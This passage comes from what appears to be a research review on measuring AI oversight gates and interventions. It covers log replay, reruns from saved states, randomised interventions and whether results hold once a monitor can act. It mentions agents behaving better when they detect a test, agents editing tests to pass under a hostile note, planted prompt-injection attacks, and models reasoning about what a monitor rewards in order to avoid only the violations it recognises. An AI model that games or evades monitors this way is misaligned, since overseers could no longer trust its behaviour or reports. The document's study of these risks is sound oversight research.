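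All three differences fell within the three-percentage-point margin the researchers had fixed in advance. That margin is wide for the airline, where the gate removed only about five points of harm. The matches are also a weak test of the assumptions, which the setup largely guaranteed because the agent never learned of the gate and a stop ended the episode. They mainly confirm that the replay software works and that the setting was stable.

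The declared value of a stop also remains untested, although the result can depend heavily on it. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, and halting a warehouse batch may leave a robot standing across an aisle. In the 1,000-episode log, the gate would have stopped 372 episodes before any harm. If each of these stops caused harm with probability p, the overall harm rate would be 0.039 + 0.372p, which stays below 10% only if p is below about 0.16. An operator can look for evidence on p in records of past emergency stops, and can at least report how large p would have to be to reverse the decision.

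### What a refusal leaves unknown

With a retry gate, logging more episodes does not show what would happen after a block. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this with two two-step systems. Without a gate, they produce the same runs with the same probabilities, and the overseer's scores are equally accurate on both. After a block at the first step, one system ends safely and the other proposes a new violation, which the gate must also block. Preventing all harm therefore takes more blocks in the second system, but no statistical method can distinguish the two from ungated runs and scores alone.

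Ray also found signs of such reactions in practice. An agent built on a small language model worked through 389 test cases containing instructions planted by an attacker, with and without a gate. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the ungated run and 5 only in the gated run. With a more lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only under a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, though some may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The strict gate let fewer attacks through, but in a larger test of 949 episodes it blocked 78% of calls and lowered task success from 25% to 18%.

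An analyst can sometimes use other parts of the log to estimate what would have happened after a refusal. Suppose a refusal in the warehouse makes robot 14 wait for one decision. The routing policy reads only positions, shelves and orders, and the log may well contain other moments when a robot stood in the same place with similar traffic around it. The policy's decisions at those moments, and what followed, are evidence of what it would do after the refusal. According to Zhao and colleagues, this method works only if every input that the changed system would feed to an unchanged component had some chance of occurring in the logged system, and if the log records those inputs and everything needed to judge the outcome.

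The old and new systems do not have to agree on any action. In a small example from the same paper, the logged system flips a coin to choose between action 0 and action 1, and the new system always takes the opposite action. If harm follows action 0 a quarter of the time and action 1 three quarters of the time, regardless of the coin, the log shows both rates, and the new system's harm rate must be one half. A language-model agent is harder to match in this way because it reads the text of the refusal, and a log-only record contains no text like it. Zhao and colleagues did not test the approach in an experiment.

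Without matching cases, the analyst can still use the log to calculate a worst-case range by assigning every open episode first its best possible outcome and then its worst. An agent that halts after any refusal could in principle produce the lower end, and an agent that breaks a rule whenever a refusal leaves it another step could produce the upper end.

Extra assumptions can narrow such ranges. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that expected outcomes change smoothly, so similar cases cannot have very different expected outcomes. They calculate the highest and lowest values consistent with the logged cases nearby. In two partly simulated examples, this gave tighter bounds than were possible without the assumption. The method needs a measure of distance between cases, which is easy to define for robot positions. For an agent's transcript,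 someone would have to decide how far a conversation with a refusal is from one without, and the width of the range would depend on that choice.

The range also tends to widen as episodes get longer, because each step is another chance for the gate to depart from the log. In a 600-episode sandbox log with up to 40 steps per episode, the share of episodes that agreed with a retry gate fell from 77% after one step to 57% after 40. By step 40, the retry gate's harm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 47%. For a stopping gate on the same log, the replayed harm rate stayed at about 4% from the fifteenth step onwards, or just under 7% if every episode with an unknown outcome was harmful.

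### Two retry gates compared with live runs

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether reruns could resolve what the log left uncertain. They recorded 7,200 sandbox episodes in which every call ran and an overseer scored each one. They used this single log to assess two retry gates, each allowing two retries. Gate 1, the more lenient one, would have blocked at least one call in 14% of the episodes, compared with 41% for Gate 2.

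During logging, the software saved a copy of the sandbox before every call whose score exceeded a low threshold, so the researchers did not need to know in advance which gates they would study. For each gate, they took every episode in which it would have blocked a call, restored the sandbox to the moment before the first block, refused that call, and let the agent continue with the gate active. They fixed their predictions before looking at the results of 14,400 live episodes, 7,200 for each gate.

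| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a block | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Harm rate, log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Harm rate, log plus reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Harm rate, live gate | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Decision from reruns | Decline | Approve |
| Decision from live runs | Decline | Approve |

The harm rate for gate 2 combines three groups of episodes. In 4,271 episodes the gate agreed with the log throughout, and 387 of these were harmful. In another 92 the first block fell on the last step, leaving the agent no step for a retry, and harm had already occurred in 23 of them. The remaining 2,837 were reruns, of which 730 were harmful, counting harm from before the block. In total, 1,140 of the 7,200 episodes were harmful, a rate of 0.158.

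The decision rule, also declared in advance, approved a gate if one-sided 95% confidence bounds put its harm rate at or below 0.25 and its task success rate at or above 0.37. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate, because both harm ranges include 0.25. With the reruns, gate 2 passed, with harm of at most 0.166 and success of at least 0.389, and gate 1 failed on harm. The live runs led to the same two decisions. If the harm ceiling had been 0.40, the log would have been enough to clear gate 1 on harm, so it makes sense to calculate the range before doing any reruns.

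The shortcut of treating each refusal as a stop gives the wrong decision for both gates when its estimates are taken at face value. It ignores all harm after the first block, so it gives the bottom of the log's range, which is 0.245 for gate 1 and 0.100 for gate 2. Gate 1's figure is just under the ceiling, so the shortcut approves it, but the live runs show that gate 1 is too harmful. The shortcut rejects gate 2 because counting every refusal as a failed task puts its success rate at 0.334, below the floor. In reality, the agent often recovered and finished the task. Applying the confidence bounds would have prevented the wrong approval, but the shortcut would then have approved neither gate.

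Two other shortcuts did not match the live harm rates. Ignoring the gate gives 0.345 for both. Deleting the blocked calls from the log and keeping the rest of each episode gives 0.311 and 0.190. These estimates happen to produce the right decisions but overstate harm by more than two percentage points. This method assumes that the agent would have continued as if it had never proposed the blocked call.

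The true rate's position within the log's range varied. The rerun estimate was about a third of the way up the range for gate 1 and about a sixth for gate 2. In an earlier test with a weaker agent, the log gave a range of 0.023 to 0.422. Reruns gave 0.029 and the live gate gave 0.030, both near the bottom, so an operator who assumed the midpoint, about 0.22, would have greatly overestimated the rate.

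The reruns used 31,706 calls to the agent, 15% of the 204,875 that the two full live tests needed. That comparison overstates the saving, because a live test can be much smaller and still reach a decision. The researchers estimated afterwards that about 2,230 live episodes per gate would have given both correct decisions at least 90% of the time. The reruns used half as many calls as this smaller test would have needed. That saving also assumes that the log already exists. If the 102,779 calls behind the log are included, the smaller live test would have needed less than half as many calls as logging and rerunning combined. An operator who is running log-only mode anyway makes no extra calls to produce the log, and reruns also avoid exposing users to an untested gate.

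Rerunning every blocked episode is not always necessary either. Gate 2 left roughly 2,500 episodes open, not counting those with earlier harm, and about 17% of these turned harmful in the reruns. If the researchers had rerun a random 200 of them and found 33 harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share would have been about 22%. Overall harm would then have been at most about 0.18, well below the ceiling, ignoring sampling error in the log. Success was closer to its floor, so checking it would have needed more reruns.

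The evidence for this method is narrow. The agents were all models from one open-weight family, with 14 billion and 27 billion parameters, and they worked in a sandbox or a simulated airline office. None of them was trying to evade oversight. The method has no defence against an agent that recognises a restored session as a test and behaves better in the rerun than it would in service. A mechanical checker assigned the harm labels, and it can miss a violation hidden inside a complicated command that leaves no visible change to the files.

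### Conditions for a valid rerun

A rerun is informative only if the agent behaves as it would have at that point in the original episode. The restored sandbox, the agent's context and its remaining budget of steps must all match the original. In the two-gate experiment, all 3,961 restored episodes passed the researchers' checks, but the checks on the sandbox covered only its files. In an earlier attempt, none of ten trial restorations to a later step passed, so the researchers used worst-case bounds for those episodes instead.

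Starting a test from a clean environment is a poor substitute for starting it from a saved one. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent worked on a task and a second took over its workspace. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of these relays. It broke them in 17.8% of runs when tested alone from a clean workspace, and in just under 12% when started from a saved copy of the workspace as the first agent had left it.

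Small restoration errors matter more when a gate's harm rate is close to the ceiling. If the reruns' estimate of the chance of harm in each open episode is off by at most γ, and a share m of all episodes is open, the estimated harm rate is off by at most mγ. Zhao and colleagues prove that once mγ is as large as the distance between the true harm rate and the ceiling, no number of reruns can reliably distinguish a safe gate from an unsafe one. For Gate 2, about 35% of episodes were open and the distance was about 0.09, so γ could have been as large as 0.26. For a gate with the same open share and a true harm rate of 0.24, γ would have to be under 0.03.

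In their experiments, reruns slightly underestimated live harm in all four comparisons with live retry gates, by between 0.001 and 0.008. For the two gates in the table, the 90% intervals for the difference exclude zero. An operator whose estimate falls just below the ceiling should therefore allow for some underestimation.

Reruns also need a control if the analyst selects episodes by their outcome. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied failed runs by agents in a simulated retailer's back office. They restored each run to a chosen step, checked that every earlier tool response was byte-for-byte identical, replaced one action and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action. When they picked the step at random, 27.7% of the placebo continuations succeeded, although nothing had changed and the agent had failed each task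 in at least two of three fresh attempts.

In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete e-mail about compensation. All five continuations with a corrected e-mail succeeded, but so did one of the five that repeated the original, so they credit the correction with 80 percentage points rather than 100. An operator who reran only the warehouse episodes that ended in a collision would face the same problem, because some would end well the second time even without a gate. Rerunning every blocked episode, or a random sample of them, avoids this bias when estimating a gate's overall harm rate, because the selection does not depend on how the episodes ended.

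Exact restoration is impossible for many real deployments. An operator can copy a sandbox, but not a warehouse floor with people on it, a customer who has already received an e-mail, or a website that has since changed. A simulator can stand in for these, but its errors then become part of γ. If no adequate simulator exists, the operator can only use the worst-case range or run a small live trial.

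### What the log has to record

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log is sufficient for replay if and only if any two episodes that look the same in the log also contribute the same amount to the result. More data cannot make up for a missing field. Suppose one system always causes harm early in an episode and another always causes it late. If the log does not record timing, the two systems' logs will be identical no matter how many episodes are recorded. Yet a gate that stops each episode between those two times would prevent all the harm from the second system and none from the first.

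Knowing when harm occurred greatly lowered the upper bounds on estimated harm rates. When researchers replayed a stopping gate on a log of 300 sandbox episodes using the timing of harm, they counted 12 harmful episodes, which put the gate's harm rate at no more than 0.064 with 95% confidence. Without the timing, they had to count all 37 episodes in which harm might have come before the stop, and the upper bound rose to 0.159. On a separate log of 1,000 episodes, the bounds were 0.051 with timing and 0.111 without it. More episodes would reduce sampling error, but in that setting the bound would level off at around 0.09 without timing, compared with 0.04 with it.

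The relevant time is when the harm became unavoidable, which may be earlier than when anyone noticed it. If a robot knocks a pallet loose at decision 12 and the pallet falls at decision 40, stopping the robot at decision 31 would not have prevented the fall. This difficulty did not arise in the sandbox because harm was defined as the forbidden command itself. A warehouse incident report that identifies only the batch would be little use for replay.

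The other fields depend on the changes that the operator may want to study:

| What to log | What it is for | When the operator can leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's scores | Finding the first deviation | The overseer gives identical scores when rerun on the same inputs |
| When each harmful action ran | Deciding whether a stop came in time | The log has every action, and a fixed checker can label them again |
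| The cost of each step | Counting expense before a stop | Another field determines it |
| Inputs, random seeds and serving mode | Rerunning the agent | The change uses only fields already in the log |

Two of these exceptions worked in the experiments. Zhao and colleagues recomputed all 3,589 of the overseer's scores in one log. In the airline setting, where the agent's tool calls fully determine the state of the bookings, they recovered the timing of harm in all 1,200 episodes. Replay does not require the verdicts, because an analyst can work them out from the scores and the threshold.

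The serving mode is the least obvious item to record. A server usually processes several requests together, and under default settings the output for one request can depend on the other requests in its batch. With inputs, seeds and serving mode matched, the agent repeated all 1,650 logged decisions. Under a different serving mode, the same model reproduced only 2 of 99 complete episodes. The log should also identify the exact version of each model and tool, partly to show whether invariance held during the trial and partly because a replacement model may reproduce none of the old model's episodes, as happened with all 99 when the researchers tried a new model.

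Once a gate has refused an action, in a rerun or in service, the record must show which proposed actions were executed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this problem in the same simulated airline environment. The environment's standard scoring program repeats an agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the booking system, which has no gate. Refused calls would have gone through during scoring, so the experimenters had to remove them from the history first.

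### Which states to save

Reruns require saved states, and an operator has to choose what to save while the log-only trial is still running. Saving everything takes a lot of storage and time. In the two-gate experiment, the 16,456 saved copies used 441 gigabytes, and each took about three seconds to make.

Zhao and colleagues show that far fewer saved states are enough for gates that block above a threshold. The first call such a gate blocks must score higher than every call before it. In the four-step example, suppose the operator may later consider any threshold from 0.15 upwards. A gate with a threshold between 0.15 and 0.20 would first block the second call, and one with a threshold from 0.20 up to 0.97 would first block the third. No gate would first block the fourth call, which scored 0.30, because any threshold low enough to block it would already have blocked the third. The operator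 therefore needs two saved states, and the software can identify each one as it occurs by comparing the new score with the highest so far.

An operator also doesn't need to save a copy of the state when the outcome is already settled, for instance when no step remains after the block, or when the question is only whether harm occurs and it already has. By this rule, 6,332 of the 16,456 copies would have been enough to estimate harm for every threshold gate in the range, and they would have taken up 173 gigabytes. An earlier copy can also replace a later one if the agent repeats the steps in between. An operator could even save only the start of each episode and rerun the whole episode every time.

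## Does a correct warning mean that intervening would help?

A correct warning does not mean that intervening would help, because it forecasts only what will happen if the acting policy carries on. The decision to intervene also depends on what the available intervention would do, and it may change nothing or make matters worse. When researchers measured both outcomes from the same point, risk scores were a poor guide to when to step in, and some interventions ruined runs that would have succeeded. A log-only record contains only the outcomes of carrying on, so it cannot show how intervening would have changed them.

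### Two states with the same risk

Suppose the warehouse overseer correctly estimates on two days that a batch has an 80% chance of failing. On Monday, robot 14 is about to enter an aisle where it would meet robot 9. On Tuesday, a pallet has already fallen across the loading bay. Holding robot 14 back would raise the chance of success from 20% to 90% on Monday but leave it at 20% on Tuesday. The operator scores a finished batch as 1, a failed one as −1 and an abandoned one as 0, and subtracts 0.05 for holding a robot.

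| | Continue | Hold robot 14 | Abandon the batch | Intervention advantage of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Tuesday | −0.60 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.05 |

The intervention advantage (the value of holding minus the value of continuing) is large on Monday and slightly negative on Tuesday, when abandoning the batch is best. The risk score depends only on what happens if the policy continues, so a rule that uses only this score must treat the two days alike and will be wrong on one of them.

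The cause of a failure often determines which remedy could work. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, notes that an alarm can reflect a difficult task, a weak model or bad luck. A retry may help if the failure was bad luck, and a stronger model may help if the first lacked the ability. The study recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions using the same number of attempts, since a second attempt may succeed by luck.

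### Measuring both outcomes from one point

Zhang and colleagues ran every alternative to measure what risk-based intervention loses. Their main experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with agents built on two small language models. They replayed a recorded episode to a chosen point, checked that each step matched the original, and then ran three branches. In one the agent continued, in another an expert planner took over, and in the third the episode ended. They scored the branches as in the warehouse example, but also subtracted 0.01 per step.

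Because all three results were known, they could calculate a controller's *regret*, the average amount by which its choices fell short of the best branch. On a scale where success and failure are two points apart, a controller that used predicted failure risk had a regret of 0.506, and one trained on the branch outcomes had a regret of 0.110. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.310 to 0.488. When choosing, both used only information available before the decision, and neither ran trial branches.

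Badly placed thresholds explain only part of this gap. When the researchers chose the risk controller's thresholds using the test results, its regret was still 0.275.

The two controllers also differed in their inputs and decision rules, so the researchers ran a matched test. They kept the 26 input features, the type of predictor and the method of choosing thresholds the same, and changed only the quantity the predictor was trained to predict.

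| What the predictor learned | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether the intervention would succeed | 0.124 |
| The intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| The value of intervening | 0.094 |

Most of the loss disappeared once the predictor learned about the intervention. Predicting the advantage of intervening did slightly worse than predicting its value, probably because the controller could also quit. If continuing is worth −1 and intervening is worth −0.9, the advantage is positive, but quitting is better than either. A version that predicted both values and compared them using a different decision rule had a regret of 0.069.

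*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) supports the same conclusion for a different kind of intervention. It tested methods for choosing which internal components of a language model to disable. Predictors trained directly on the loss caused by each choice reduced that loss by 18.5% on one model and 8.9% on another, compared with predictors that used the same features to estimate average effects. In a separate task, a monitor identified policy violations perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but used a fixed budget of interventions poorly because it ignored how much harm each violation would do.

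### Why recalibration cannot help

Calibrating the risk scores, so that runs scored at 80% fail 80% of the time, would not distinguish Monday's warehouse score from Tuesday's. Both were already correct, and a recalibration that changed Monday's score from 0.80 to 0.65 would change Tuesday's to 0.65 as well.

The general argument takes one line. Let g(h) be the score, t a threshold, and T any strictly increasing recalibration. Then

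T(g(h)) > T(t) exactly when g(h) > t.

Every threshold on the new score therefore picks out the same states as some threshold on the old one. If the operator can choose any threshold, recalibration adds no new rules.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on the agents' self-reported confidence. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth increasing curve to the scores, cut the average gap between stated and observed frequencies from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Isotonic regression, which can merge neighbouring scores, raised the regret of the failure score from 0.358 to 0.462.

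A perfect forecast of failure would not have solved the problem either, because it would not have shown which cases the expert could rescue. At points with a failure score above 0.7, the best action was to intervene in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%. Continuing was the wrong choice in both groups.

Calibration is still useful where a person reads the probability, or where a rule multiplies it by the size of a loss. In one special case, it is also enough to decide when to intervene. Suppose an intervention always succeeds and has a net value of 0.9, while continuing is worth 1 if it succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. With a failure probability of p, continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p on average, so intervening is better whenever p exceeds 1/15. The operator then needs only the risk score, because intervening always has the same value.

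### A real handoff, and weaker interventions

Because the expert planner was close to an ideal rescuer, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 300 new household tasks, with the language model GPT-5.4 taking over from the agent. This time the controllers made their decisions live, after each of the agent's steps.

| Rule | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
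| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Use the failure score | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Use a controller trained on branch outcomes | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |

The controller trained on branch outcomes succeeded more often with fewer handoffs. Its score is less impressive in absolute terms, because quitting every task at the first decision would have scored −0.010. The experiment also did not separate the benefit of better handoffs from the benefit of better quitting. The agent failed three-quarters of its tasks when left alone, so the controller had many more runs to rescue than an operator should expect from a system already fit for deployment.

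The gains were smaller elsewhere. Training on branch outcomes reduced regret by 0.076 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and by 0.029 on a set of mathematics problems. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the reduction was 0.019, with an interval that included zero. The intervention on the mathematics problems and HotpotQA was weak, since the same model just worked out its answer again with a tool. When the researchers replaced this with an intervention that always gave the right answer, the gain on the mathematics problems rose from 0.028 to 0.127. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, which suggests that the failure score already supported most of the decisions there.

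An operator therefore has to evaluate an overseer together with a particular intervention. In a small ALFWorld pilot, the researchers prompted the agent's own model to reflect or replan. They found no more than one point out of eight where this worked better than letting the agent continue. Good timing cannot help much if the overseer's only intervention rarely works.

### How a justified intervention does harm

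Vasudev and colleagues found that an accurate critic sharply lowered one agent's success rate, and they traced the damage to when the critic intervened. They compared matched runs with and without the critic and counted *recoveries*, where a failure became a success, and *disruptions*, where a success became a failure. On HotpotQA, every disruption they observed followed an intervention at one of the first two steps, in a run where the agent would have succeeded immediately. Undoing the agent's first action often led it to abandon a correct answer and start unnecessary searches, which triggered further interventions.

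Those were false alarms, but choosing better when to intervene would have helped little. An agent that answered 57% of the questions alone answered 51% with the critic, and 49% when interventions came at random at the same rate, so most of the loss came from the interruptions themselves. If the critic had intervened only on runs that were going to fail, success rates across three agents would have risen by four to eight percentage points. Intervention helped a little in ALFWorld, where the agents usually failed and there was less to disrupt. One agent's success rate there rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

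An intervention can do harm even when the diagnosis is certain. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an ALFWorld agent an observation from two actions earlier. From that point, they ran one branch in which the agent carried on and another in which the software looked at the room again and showed the agent the result. Over 106 tasks, this refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the original observation had been correct, the corresponding counts were 2 and 6.

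The average effect on the out-of-date cases was a gain of 6.6 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 16.0. This average does not show those ten ruined tasks. In another set of tasks, the refresh rescued ten, and eight of them still succeeded when the software repeated the look but hid what it found, so most of these rescues did not depend on the fresh information that the refresh was meant to supply.

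Xiao and colleagues used such pairs to train a router that refreshes only when it predicts a benefit. Over 300 new episodes, the router raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 rescues and 2 harms. A simpler rule that refreshed about as often, based only on detecting faulty observations, raised success by 2.0 points. The one-point difference has an interval from −0.67 to 2.67, so this experiment does not establish that predicting the benefit works better than detecting the fault. The matched test by Zhang and colleagues is much stronger evidence on that question.

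### Why log-only data cannot supply the effect

All these measurements needed runs where the intervention happened. Statisticians can often estimate the effect of an action from logs without running a new experiment, provided that the logged system sometimes took the action and sometimes did not. The standard tool is inverse-probability weighting. For each logged decision i, let H be the history, Y the outcome, and A equal 1 if the overseer intervened and 0 if it did not. Let e(H) be the probability of intervening given that history. The estimated average effect over n decisions is

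(1/n) Σ [ AᵢYᵢ / e(Hᵢ) − (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Hᵢ)) ].

Dividing each outcome by the probability of intervention makes up for missing cases. If the overseer intervened in a quarter of similar situations, each outcome with an intervention counts four times, once for itself and three times for the situations where the overseer didn't intervene.

In log-only mode, A and e(H) are both 0 at every decision. The second part of the formula reduces to the average of the logged outcomes, which is a sound estimate of what happens without intervention. The first part becomes zero divided by zero, so the formula as a whole is undefined.

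Software can hide the lack of data on interventions. A program that adds up only the decisions where an intervention took place will find none and return zero. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes this result for logs that contain only actions the new policy would never take. If an average of 44 orders left the warehouse on time, the program would report an intervention effect of −44, as though no orders would leave on time if a robot were held. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), the bias in such cases is determined by the expected outcome of the missing actions, which is what the operator wanted to learn here.

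A more sophisticated formula would not help estimate the effect of intervening. As Ray's two systems illustrate, the log-only record is the same whether holding a robot gains ten orders or loses ten. Any estimate of the effect from a statistical model would come from the model's assumptions.

*Positivity*, or *full support*, requires that every action under study have some chance of appearing in the log. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) formally defines this requirement, which log-only mode violates completely. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats logging without randomness as the extreme case, in which existing estimators fail.

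A fixed rule can still be informative if it treats similar cases differently. The estimator in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses similar cases for which the logged system chose different actions. An enforcing gate with a threshold of 0.8 produces such cases, since it blocks a move that scores 0.81 and allows one that scores 0.79. In log-only mode both moves go ahead, so crossing the threshold doesn't affect the outcome.

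Replaying the logs with a declared value for episodes the overseer would have stopped, or calculating worst-case bounds, can still settle some decisions. But measuring the effect of a refusal or a handoff requires letting the overseer act.

### Randomising the intervention

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomize interventions within each episode. At every eligible decision, the software records the history and the agent's proposed action, then either intervenes or lets the action run, each with probability one half. The episode continues, and the next eligible decision is randomized separately. The inverse-probability formula works because e(H), the probability of intervening, is 0.5 at every eligible decision. The method does not need saved states or access to the agent's internals.

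The design requires a more careful definition of the effect, because one intervention changes the decisions that follow. Write Y(1; π) for the final outcome if the overseer intervenes now and follows policy π afterwards, and Y(0; π) for the outcome if it does not intervene now and then follows π. The effect of one intervention at history h is

b(h; π) = E[ Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h ].

This is the intervention advantage with the policy for later decisions, π, stated explicitly. The policy π might continue the coin tosses or never intervene again, and the advantage can differ between the two.

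The gain from a whole policy π is V(π) − V(never intervene), where V is the expected outcome when the overseer follows a policy from the start. This gain generally differs from the sum of the effects of single interventions. For example, if holding robot 14 at decision 31 clears the aisle, the objection at decision 32 never arises, and a second hold would have no value.

The estimate of one intervention's effect when later tosses continue relies on the known probabilities. For the other quantities, Sawarni and colleagues also had to assume a model of how effects vary with the history, and their intervals are valid only if that model is correct. They applied the design to three benchmarks.

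In τ-bench Retail, a customer-service agent looks up accounts and changes orders. The intervention was a review by a stronger model, which could approve the proposed tool call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. With an agent built on GPT-5 nano, review improved task success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The benefit was clear for the tools that cancel orders and change items, but not for the one that changes payments. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the effect of review was close to zero across all calls that read data, but positive for those that fetched account details.

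The researchers also checked their policy estimates on this benchmark by running 456 new episodes under each of nine policies, such as reviewing only calls for order details. The model-based and direct estimates both showed a gain for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the model-based interval for eight.

In ToolSandbox, where an agent operates a simulated phone, reviewing tool calls for time and calculation raised the GPT-5 nano agent's score by an estimated 1.8 points out of 100 (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The study estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if review had no effect, two or three of 49 such intervals would be expected to exclude zero, so the timestamp result is best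 treated as a candidate for a follow-up trial.

ImpossibleBench gives coding agents tests that may contradict each other, to see whether they cheat. The intervention was a hostile note encouraging the agent to edit the tests. The note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 6.1) after the first failed submission and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth, when one attempt was left. The effect was 5.7 points when at least 80% of tests were passing, compared with 0.3 points when fewer than half were. The note's effect thus differed by stage, although the intervals for the first and fifth failures overlap.

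Randomly choosing which objections to act on ends log-only mode, because some interventions take effect. For flagged actions, the only added risk is harm from intervening, since the acting policy would otherwise have carried out all of them. An operator can also intervene on fewer than half of the objections, but intervening on one in ten would need nearly three times as many decisions as intervening on half for the same precision, assuming outcomes vary equally with and without intervention.

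The effect of intervening is hard to estimate precisely when objections are rare. In the warehouse trial, 90 of the 1,000 episodes contained an objection. If the operator tossed a coin to decide whether to act on the first objection in each, and about half of the batches succeeded either way, the estimated effect on success would be uncertain by about 21 percentage points in each direction. Reducing that to five points would take around 17,000 episodes. Randomising at every objection would provide more information per episode, though objections in the same episode share an outcome.

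### One intervention or many

Testing a single intervention and testing a whole policy can give opposite results. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) branched ToolSandbox episodes at 1,036 decision points. At each point, they forced the agent to take each permitted kind of action in a separate branch (ask the user, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one). The original agent then finished the episode. They trained a controller on the 3,115 outcomes and let it direct an agent.

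When the controller stayed in charge throughout, it overrode the agent at 93% of decisions, and the benchmark score fell by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then added a rule that returned control to the agent for the rest of the episode after the controller proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23% of decisions, and the score rose to 0.034 above that of the agent alone. The training outcomes came from single forced turns followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so they gave no direct evidence about the effects of a long series of overrides.

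The effect also depended on how many repeats were allowed before the handback. On task families absent from training, the controller raised the score by 0.036 when it handed back after two repeats, by 0.023 after three and by 0.004 after four, but lowered it by 0.007 after five. The study could not show that the learned controller did better than a fixed schedule of actions that intervened about as often, so much of the gain may have come from intervening sparingly.

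Overall scores rose with the handback rule, but critical errors (irreversible actions taken without the required authorisation) also became more common in every evaluation of the rule that reported them separately. The overall score would have misled an operator who wanted the overseer to prevent such errors.

The branch outcomes were unstable. Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling three times with the model's temperature at zero, and the best action changed at 345 of 725 shared decision points. Averages were steadier, and the best single action to use everywhere was the same each time. Zhang and colleagues found more stable results in ALFWorld, where averaging five reruns changed the best action at only 3 of 72 points. An operator who plans to train an overseer on branches should rerun some of them first.

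Cutting branches short can do more damage than noise. In a second environment, Liu and colleagues stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns to save time. The scoring program gave zero to any episode that had not ended naturally, and the only action that ended an episode was handing the task to a human. The controllers trained on these scores chose the handoff at all 6,771 test decisions.

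## When does evidence from log-only mode stop applying?

Findings from a log-only period carry over only if the system behaves the same way once the overseer can act, and giving the overseer that power can itself change the system. The AI being overseen may learn that the overseer can block its actions, refusals may put it in situations that never arose during the trial, and the people around it may watch less closely. Suppliers also replace models. The problem is harder if a system behaves well only while its choices have no effect, or only while someone is assessing it, because a longer log may not reveal this at all.

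### Agents that know about the gate

Keeping the acting policy unaware of the overseer is harder after the overseer's promotion. A company may want to tell its agent about the gate so that it understands refusals, and a retry gate has to return some message when it refuses an action.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of such an announcement on a coding agent. They ran 400 matched sets of episodes, using the same task and random seed within each set, under three conditions: every call ran, a stopping gate was active but the prompt did not mention it, or the prompt announced the same gate. The unannounced gate stopped 153 of 400 episodes, close to the 152 predicted by replay. The announced gate stopped 181, an increase of 7 percentage points over the unannounced gate (95% interval 1.9 to 12.0).

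Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes under each condition, including the one with no gate. The announcement led to 28 more stopped episodes with no measured reduction in harm, although ten cases per condition are too few to rule out a moderate change.

The experiment does not show why the agent behaved differently. Zhao and colleagues point out that the agent could have been reacting to the gate or to any change in the prompt. A fourth condition, with an unrelated sentence of similar length, would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The experiment also tested only one wording and one agent, so another agent might become more careful when told about a gate.

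An operator who plans to announce the gate to the agent should therefore test the announcement first, in paired runs with and without it. Adding the notice to a log-only trial tests its effect only partly, because once a risky action goes through, the agent has evidence that the announced gate isn't working, and its later behaviour may reflect that.

An agent that knows about the overseer may also try to satisfy it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The definition counts a deployment monitor as a grader. Versions of several leading models saved during training have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. If an agent does this once the overseer is allowed to act, it might avoid the violations that the overseer recognises but still commit others. The overseer's objections would then fall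 by more than harm does, so the operator should keep reviewing a random sample of approved actions.

The warehouse routing policy cannot read an announcement, but its behavior could still change if the operator retrained it on episodes recorded under the gate.

### After the first refusal

Even if nobody announces the gate, a refusal changes what happens next. In the logged episode, robot 14 entered aisle 6 at decision 31 despite the overseer's objection. With a retry gate in force, the same episode might continue like this:

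1. At decision 31, the overseer refuses the move. The policy proposes aisle 7 instead, and the overseer approves it.
2. At decision 33, robot 22 needs aisle 7 to reach the packing station. The overseer refuses because robot 14 is in the way, so robot 22 waits at the junction.
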